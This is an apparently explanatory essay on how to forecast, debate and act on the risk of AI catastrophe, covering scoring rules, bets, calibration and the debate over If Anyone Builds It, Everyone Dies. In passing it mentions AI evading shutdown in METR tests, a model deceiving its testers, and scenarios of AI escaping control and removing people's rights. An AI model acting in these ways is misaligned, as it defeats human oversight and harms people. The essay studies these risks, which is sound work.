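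Some questions score zero because their answers would not change a forecaster's estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be behind many of the costliest cyberattacks and a security breach would have killed or injured at least a hundred people. She put the chance of catastrophe at 3% whether or not this happened, so following news about cyberattacks won't help her update that estimate.

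Rosenberg and colleagues looked for each participant's own best question. The typical worried participant's scored 5.3% of the maximum, and the typical sceptic's scored 9.5%. For a sceptic at 1%, a score of 9.5% is like that of an event with a 20% chance of happening, which would raise her estimate to about 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. The shutdown test at the start of this section, which would take you from 10% to either 30% or 5%, would score about 14%, which is better than most of the participants managed in two months.

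McCaslin and colleagues turned their interviews into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters to rate them. They then compared some of these with popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative. One of the most informative was whether AI systems would take basic rights from many people, for example by keeping 5% of a country's adult citizens from voting. It provided 3.6% of the maximum possible information, compared with 0.3% for the most informative popular question.

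The factor of nine is very uncertain because it comes from only eight raters, who made some of their forecasts in under a minute. The ratings also record only what people say would change their minds. They don't show that people will change them, or that the signs really do come before catastrophe. When questions begin to resolve in 2030, the institute hopes to check whether people do change their minds. In the meantime, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast the four most informative signs and the risk of catastrophe with and without each one.

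### Would the answer bring two people together?

A question can matter a great deal to one person without reducing her disagreement with another. The institute's measure for this is the value of discrimination, which is how much two people disagree now minus how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer. The disagreement between credences a and b is K(a, b) + K(b, a), which simplifies to

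D = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b).

In the institute's example, Alice is almost sure that AGI is coming and Bob is almost sure that it isn't, but they agree about how dangerous it would be.

| | Alice | Bob | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI | 99% | 1% | |
| Catastrophe, estimate now | 60% | 1% | 1.28 |
| Catastrophe if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 60% | 0.4% | 1.53 |

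The institute weights the last two rows by averaging both sides' log-odds for AGI, which gives 50%. The value of discrimination is then 1.28 − 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 1.53, or about 0.52, so the two sides can expect their disagreement to shrink by about 40%.

However, neither Alice nor Bob believes the 50%. Alice's forecast implies that they will almost certainly end up agreeing, while Bob's implies that they will probably end up further apart, with an expected disagreement of 0.99 × 1.53, or 1.52. They can therefore agree that this is a good question to watch and still disagree about whether the answer will bring them closer together.

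In the adversarial collaboration, the question expected to narrow disagreement the most was whether METR would find that AI could evade shutdown. In one typical pair, the worried participant put the risk at 22.9% and the sceptic put it at 0.2%. If METR found these abilities, the worried participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic only to 0.22%, which would widen the gap between them in percentage points. The gap would narrow only if METR found nothing, because the worried participant would then fall to 19.4%. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected narrowing of 1.2 points for this pair, but they applied a percentage from the logarithmic scale to a gap in percentage points. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 1.0.

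Resolving some questions would widen disagreement. One worried participant, who put the risk at 30%, gave a 20% chance that three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. If they did, he would lower his estimate to 15%, and if they didn't, he would raise it to about 34%. The sceptic paired with him put the risk at one in a billion and would keep that estimate either way. Since the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, the two can expect to disagree more in 2030 than in 2023.

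### Writing it down, and betting on it

A person who has found a good sign can write down the event, the deadline, who will judge it, and her credence in catastrophe now, if the event happens, and if it doesn't. She might write, "By the end of 2030, METR reports that an AI system can evade shutdown outside the laboratory. I give this 20%. I now put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and would raise it to 13% if this happens and lower it to 3% if it doesn't." The numbers pass the averaging test, because 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%. This record will make it harder for her to decide afterwards that the event never mattered.

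She should also describe the event she is imagining, because Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who read the same question about an AI resisting shutdown may picture different events. A worried person might picture a machine defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless case that barely meets the definition. She should also say whether she is judging the event's effects or what it reveals. A law requiring safety tests might make AI safer, but governments might pass it only because AI had become alarming, so someone could reasonably be more worried after the law than before.

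Agreeing on a test in advance works when people can run it. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues brought together researchers who disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Both camps helped to refine the designs of two experiments before anyone collected data, and their confidence in the main hypotheses converged once they saw the results. The study did not compare this approach with other ways of settling a dispute. An experiment could also answer the researchers' question straight away, whereas nobody can run a similar test on human extinction by 2100.

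In February 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published forecasts on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expected fairly smooth progress, gave this less than 8%. Yudkowsky, who thought sudden jumps more likely, gave it more than 16%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, which favoured Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of about 2. Someone who had been undecided between their views of AI progress should therefore have moved from 50% to about 67% in favour of Yudkowsky's. If no AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 0.92/0.84, or 1.1, in favour of Christiano.

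This is useful but weak evidence. Both men thought the event would probably not happen, and the bet was about the pace of progress, so it is little help in judging whether AI will escape human control. Well-known bets are not always informative. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have bet on whether, by 2029, a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. According to the ratings that McCaslin and colleagues collected, learning the answer would give a superforecaster about 0.3% of the maximum information about extinction.

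Nobody could collect on a bet after human extinction, but the person worried about it can be paid first. A sceptic might pay her $100 today, and she would pay back $150 at the end of 2030 if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, she should expect to gain if she thinks the chance of extinction by then is above one in three. But she might also accept because she needs $100, and someone who expects a catastrophe in 2045 should refuse.

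Betting is not clearly better than scoring people's stated probabilities, even on short-range questions. The Good Judgment Project used scoring with volunteers in a four-year contest run by an American intelligence research agency. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that the project's best forecasts were about 34% more accurate than a market where intelligence analysts traded with access to classified information.

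### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring grades forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the unknown answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, she should predict that their median will match her own best estimate of the truth.

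Suppose three forecasters have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, none of them can gain by changing her answer alone, so they may never do the work. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, the other two have to do it too to match her.

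In an experiment using questions whose answers became known, people scored on how well they predicted other forecasters' estimates were about as accurate as people scored against the real outcome. Both groups were more accurate than people who were not scored. Karger and colleagues then asked superforecasters to predict one another's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The forecasters largely agreed on a ranking, which the researchers still considered sensible in hindsight. This is weaker support for the method, since nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy.

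The method also gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. If a forecaster has read an important article in a language that few others understand, she has reason to leave it out of her forecast, because the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams reduce the problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

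A bias that everyone shares is harder to remove. Karger and colleagues rely on superforecasters being well calibrated, but superforecasters showed this on questions with short deadlines. If the 2022 tournament had scored forecasters on how well they predicted a group's answers to its question on extinction from AI, a forecaster who wanted the prize should have said 0.38% if she was predicting superforecasters and 3% if she was predicting experts, whatever she believed herself. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend this method for such questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, but they acknowledge that the gains in information may be modest and reach only one to five years ahead.

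### Training your own judgement

Telling people to be fair does little to make them fairer, but a more specific instruction can help. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. They told some participants to be unbiased, but these people still favoured the studies that supported their side, and their views became more extreme. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. This group judged the two sides' studies much more evenly, and their views did not become more extreme.

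Anyone reading a paper on AI risk can use a technique called considering the opposite. For example, a sceptic who dismisses an experiment in which a model deceived its testers can ask whether she would accept the same method if the model had been honest. A 1984 experiment shows that this question makes people more even-handed, but not that it makes their beliefs more accurate, which nobody can yet measure for beliefs about extinction.

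A more demanding exercise is to state the other side's case so well that its supporters accept it as their own. In the adversarial collaboration, both sides could mostly summarise each other's arguments, yet their views hardly changed. But the organisers judged this by comparing the two sides' lists, and never asked participants whether their opponents had understood them. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood their arguments. So the study did not fully test the exercise, though it suggests that a good summary alone changes few minds. Someone trying the exercise can send her summary to an opponent and keep revising it until the opponent has nothing to correct.

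Calibration training is the method with the best evidence. You answer many questions with probabilities, group your answers by how sure you were, and compare each group with the results. Sites such as GJ Open, which is meant for anyone who wants to improve (*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*), provide the questions and the scores. The Good Judgment Project gave randomly chosen forecasters less than an hour of training in probability and common biases. In each of the four years, they scored roughly 6–11% better than untrained forecasters.

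The project's overall results were more impressive. Its best forecasts were 35–72% more accurate than those of the other research teams, and according to *Research summary prediction polling*, its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Training was only part of the reason, since those forecasts also benefited from how the project chose forecasters and combined their answers.

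Very low probabilities take many questions to check. A forecaster who gives 70% to claims that turn out to be true 60% of the time can discover this from about 85 answers, but one whose "1%" events happen 2% of the time needs about 400. Many sceptics put extinction from AI below 1%, so even a keen forecaster may never learn whether she is good at estimating probabilities that low.

It is also unclear how far into the future forecasting skill extends. In a six-year online competition that Good Judgment used to compare superforecasters with other participants, the average question was open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one longer test, by Philip Tetlock and others, in which experts on world politics made forecasts 25 years ahead. On at least some kinds of question, the experts beat a simple extrapolation from past rates, but they were much less accurate than they had been over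 two years or less. This gives some reason to think that judgement helps with long-range forecasts, but the test covered slow changes in world politics, which have a history that experts can study.

### When both sides expect the same five years

None of these methods can settle a dispute between people who expect the same near future. Suppose a sceptical view and a worried view of AI both imply a 30% chance of some event by 2031. The likelihood ratio between the two views is 0.3/0.3 if the event happens and 0.7/0.7 if it doesn't. Both ratios equal 1, so someone who began undecided between the views stays undecided, however many events of this kind they observe.

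The debate over AI risk is hard to test partly because the two sides often make similar short-term predictions. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often agreed about short-term developments in AI, and some of the best-known rivals in the debate later looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Where the groups do differ, it is often about pace. The median expert expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI reached gold-medal level in 2025, which surprised both groups, though it surprised the experts less. That result could not show which group was right about what very capable AI will do.

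Quiet years provide little evidence against the worried view if it predicts trouble only later, or without much warning. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* works through a similar case about the war in Ukraine. One theory puts the chance that Russia will use a nuclear weapon at 2% each time the West sends Ukraine a new type of arms, and the other puts it at zero. Someone who starts at 50% on each theory should still give the first 48.5% after three deliveries without a nuclear attack. It would take 109 such deliveries in all to bring the first theory down to 10%.

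People who disagree about extinction can at least work out when to expect evidence that bears on their disagreement. They can each write down what they expect for 2030, 2035, 2040 and so on, then compare forecasts to find the first date at which one of them thinks an event at least twice as likely as the other does. If that date is 2045, neither should expect the news to persuade the other before then.

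Several signs together might be stronger evidence than any one of them. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants how they would react to more than one surprise. Ten independent events that each favoured one side by a ratio of 1.3 would together favour it by almost 14. But signs of AI progress tend to arrive together and for the same reasons, so ten of them would usually be much weaker evidence than ten independent events.

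## How sure should you sound, and how should you act while unsure?

People who won't learn for decades whether they were right about AI risk still have to decide what to tell others and what to do in the meantime. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% could truthfully tell a politician either that the danger is grave or that the question is open.

### The case for bluntness

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They do not claim to know when this will happen. They think dates are hard to predict, but the outcome of building superintelligence soon can be "an easy call". A favourable *Book Review* that quotes these passages accepts the claim but adds "probably"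 before "dies". Yudkowsky and Soares also include a story about how an AI might kill everyone, but they explain in their online *Resources for Part II* that it is not a prediction.

The claim in the title is conditional, so it does not give a p(doom) by itself. Someone who is 95% sure of it, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that anyone will build superintelligence this century, should put the chance of extinction from this cause at 19%.

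Soares defends plain speaking in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He wants people to "say what they actually believe about AI dangers, loudly and often", because listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat it as shameful. He thinks caution can also look dishonest. His example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI might cause extinction. He asks why they were requesting annual reports if they really believed that everyone might die.

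A friend who had helped to draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits that the veto fits both views. He gives more weight to the response to his book. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and nobody showed a more cautious book to a similar group. The endorsements show that some influential readers will tolerate a blunt message, but they don't show that it persuades better than a careful one.

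### Critics who share the worry

Many critics of the book are themselves worried about AI. In the comments on Raemon (2025), *The title is reasonable*, the AI researcher Neel Nanda calls the authors "unreasonably overconfident" and expects many readers to reject the message for that reason. He thinks a risk above 20% is easy to defend and would justify many of the same actions as a risk above 98%, which is very hard to defend. A reader who puts the risk at 5% needs evidence almost 200 times as strong to reach 98% as to reach 20%.

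Raemon replied that critics should say which step of the argument they reject instead of reacting to how confident the authors sound. Nanda answered that his main objection was not to any single step. He thought many of the steps could be true or false, and that the evidence for them was too thin to support near certainty. This is a legitimate objection, since a person can doubt a conclusion without knowing which step is wrong.

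Soares complains that people call him over-confident instead of saying that they too want AI development stopped. In a post that Raemon quotes, he writes that "we all agree that the status quo is insane". The philosopher William MacAskill accepts that the situation is alarming but fears that the book will do harm. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that if people hear that only a worldwide ban can save them, and think a ban will never happen, they may give up. He recalls a possible donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but dismissed the cause because they took "AI safety" to mean "stop AI development". This is one conversation, and MacAskill was guessing when he blamed an article by Yudkowsky for the donor's reaction.

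In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier is more concerned about the effect on inquiry, and writes that Yudkowsky and Soares are "persistently unable to update their priors". In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AI by hand, and concluded that its values would end up alien to ours. In their book, he and Soares point out that engineers now grow AI through training instead, and treat this as a reason to expect alien values. Opposite facts about how AI is made can't both support the same conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their conclusion holds for any method, but then growing AI is no evidence for it.

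Collier also thinks the argument depends on AI improving in a sudden leap, because gradual progress would let people learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky denies that the argument depends on a leap. *A reply to MacAskill* compares gradual progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. The comparison holds only if weaker systems will teach people too little to help, which is what the two sides dispute.

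### Confident dismissals

Yudkowsky once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions this failed prediction, but adds that "you can be overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Someone's bad record is a reason to give their warnings less weight, but it is not a reason to believe the opposite.

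Some sceptics go from rejecting the arguments for danger to confidently denying the danger. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book it reviews makes an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence, but the review's own title is also a confident prediction. If the book's arguments are worthless, a reader who put the risk at 10% before reading it should go back to 10%. She would need evidence against the danger to go much lower. The title of Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, claims only that the case is unproven.

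In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that with so much at stake, people need very strong evidence before "concluding there is nothing to worry about". This is good advice about precautions, because a small chance of an enormous loss can justify some expense, but it is not evidence of how probable the loss is.

### What listeners make of confidence

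Confident speakers usually have an advantage until listeners catch them in a mistake. In two experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses who had made an error. The error hurt witnesses more if they had been sure of the mistaken detail, and afterwards a less confident witness could seem more credible than a confident one.

In a further series of studies published in 2019, Tenney and other colleagues had people assess possible advisers and collaborators. At first, participants preferred the over-confident candidates. Once they saw how everyone had performed, they thought less of candidates who had expressed over-confidence in words than of the cautious ones. But they still preferred candidates who had shown it only through their manner, apparently because a confident manner makes no claim that anyone can prove false. A prediction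 of extinction with no date is similarly hard to prove false, unlike one with the deadline "no later than 2010".

Admitting uncertainty seems to hurt a speaker's credibility less than many speakers fear. In 2018 Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave probabilities or ranges. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments on facts such as unemployment figures, with 5,780 people in all. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Stating the uncertainty lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers described it in words instead of numbers.

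None of these studies was about human extinction, and a range such as 1% to 40% is far wider than the margin on an unemployment figure. They still suggest that a speaker can be firm without exaggerating, for instance by saying, "I think there is a 25% chance that this kills everyone, and that is far too high." Soares's advice to say what you believe implies the same for someone who believes 25%. He says that courage is about a message's content, not its tone, and accepts that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash.

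Vague wording can mislead as badly as exaggeration. In his review of the book, MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". The person who replied thought this might mean a chance of 1 in 10,000. MacAskill's actual estimate was between 1% and 10%, and including it could have prevented much of the argument that followed.

### Making a bold forecast testable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The forecast has a date, but people could argue for years about whether a system met the description. Later that year, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the forecast precise enough to be proved wrong.

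The essay lists three things powerful AI should be able to do. The first is to carry out AI research with essentially no human help, at least about as fast as people do. The second is to do nearly all the remote work of any given company or laboratory in most scientific fields. The third is to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though not all at once, because there might not be enough computing power. If AI systems plainly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed.

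Anthropic gave no probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also used weaker words such as "could". Redwood Research assumed a probability of about 50% for Anthropic's forecast and gave its own estimate as 6%. If powerful AI arrives in time, that will favour Anthropic's view by a likelihood ratio of about 8. If it doesn't, the ratio will be only 1.9 in favour of the sceptical view, and someone who started undecided should then be about 65% confident in that view. The essay warns against concluding too much from a single miss, but says that people who made the forecast should admit it if they were wrong.

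The essay also worked backwards to signs that could be checked before 2027, by compressing the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
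| December 2026 | | Essentially all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Essentially all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Everything in the definition of powerful AI |

These are Redwood Research's guesses about what Anthropic should have expected, and they assume fairly smooth progress. Someone who expected a late breakthrough could see every milestone before December missed and still think the forecast sound. But this defense would be weak unless they had said beforehand that they expected progress to come late.

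A sceptic who gives a precise forecast can also be corrected. The essay's main reason for doubt was METR's trend, which suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The Mythos preview passed that mark in May, well ahead of the trend, so the 6% now looks too low. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 also suggests that it is too low, though much of that year falls after the July deadline.

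### Should a probability of extinction guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier drivers, but there are no comparable past cases for extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid using well-tested physics, but no theory of AI is nearly as good. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement.

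Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone estimates small risks accurately, because scoring hardly penalizes exaggerating them. Suppose an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance and a forecaster always says 1%. Her estimate is a hundred times too high, but it adds only about 0.0001 to her expected Brier score on each question. They also object on political grounds, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's hunch is not one.

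The usual reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities, because every decision implies one. A precaution is worth its cost if

chance of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × size of the loss > cost.

Suppose a safety rule would remove a fifth of the risk, and a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%. A government that rejects it is acting as if the chance were lower, whether or not any official has named a figure. The rule would not be worth having at the tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38%, but it would be at the surveyed AI researchers' 5%.

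This reply is correct, but it does not make the estimates more reliable. The share of the risk that the rule would remove is also a guess, and if it were only a fiftieth, the threshold would rise to 5%. The calculation is most useful for checking whether a disagreement about p(doom) matters to a particular decision. If every serious estimate is on the same side of the threshold, as may be true for the measures that both camps already accept, officials can act without settling on a number. If the estimates fall on both sides, an official who picks one should explain why, which is much of what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

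### Planning for a wide range of dates

A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates before 2027 or so and another 10% to dates beyond 2050. By American presidential term, he gave 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. By his estimates, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

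One reason to plan across the whole range of possible dates for transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes civilisation as a whole) is that experts disagree. To settle on a few years, a person must assume that most of the well-informed people who disagree with her are wrong. A plan built around today's politicians and companies would also be of little use if transformative AI arrived in 2035, because by then different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may feel very differently about AI.

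Slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book, do best if transformative AI arrives late, but the chance that it arrives early reduces their value less than people expect. If a book needs five years to have an effect, and there is a 20% chance of transformative AI within that time, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

People who would rather concentrate on early dates accept the uncertainty but think that work aimed at them does more good. They argue that if AI comes soon, fewer people will have prepared, and the danger is probably greater because there is less time to make AI safe. Planning is also easier because the world will be more like today's. A project that finishes in ten years can't help with AI that arrives in three, but they think work done for an early arrival will usually still be useful if AI comes late.

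These are good reasons to give early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify. How much more depends on what everyone else is doing. Governments and universities have done little to prepare for an early arrival, but people in AI safety may already be focusing on it so much that they neglect slow projects.

### A doctorate or a job?

Suppose a student thinks there is a 25% chance of transformative AI within three years. She can start work on AI safety now, or first do a doctorate that would take at least three years. She estimates how much good each choice would do, in arbitrary units.

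| | AI within three years (25%) | AI later (75%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start work now | 4 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Doctorate first | 0 | 16 | 12 |

She should take the doctorate, even though there is a one in four chance that it will be wasted. She doesn't need to be sure of the 25%, because with these values the doctorate is the better choice at any probability below 60%. That would still be true if her estimate were off by a factor of two.

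The argument for early dates could change her mind, but the job would be the better choice only if work done before an early arrival were more than 4.5 times as valuable as she assumed. Another student might expect less from a doctorate, say 12 units instead of 16 if AI comes later. His expected values would be 8.5 for the job and 9 for the doctorate, and he should take the job if early work is more than 1.5 times as valuable as he assumed. The two students have the same timelines and are equally humble about them, but they can reasonably choose differently because the doctorate would help her more than him.

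### Neither delay nor haste

A minister who hears that experts can't agree on a date may feel free to assume whichever date suits him. That is like a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that a nearby volcano will erupt next year because it might not. But an uncertain danger doesn't always call for drastic action. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander lists other catastrophes that some people predict, such as falling sperm counts or the death of insects, and admits that he mostly ignores them. He writes that if people had acted drastically on every such warning, they would have overturned society dozens of times for nothing. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force. But waiting for proof left countries unprepared for COVID-19.

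Whether to wait depends largely on whether the answer will come in time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A precaution costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100. Acting now costs 10 whatever happens. Waiting for a test that will reveal the truth means paying the 10 only if the danger is real, but a real danger may strike before the result comes. If s is the chance that it does,

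expected cost of waiting = 0.2 × (100s + 10(1 − s)) = 2 + 18s.

Waiting has an average loss of 5.6 if s is 20%, which is better than acting now, and 14.6 if s is 70%, which is worse. The person is equally unsure in both cases whether the danger is real.

Much of the dispute between MIRI and moderates in AI safety is about whether a clear enough warning will come in time. Alexander and other moderates want to build up knowledge and good rules now, and expect to have a better understanding of the danger and more public support by the time AI becomes truly frightening. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a clear enough warning before it is too late, so they want governments to stop the research at once.
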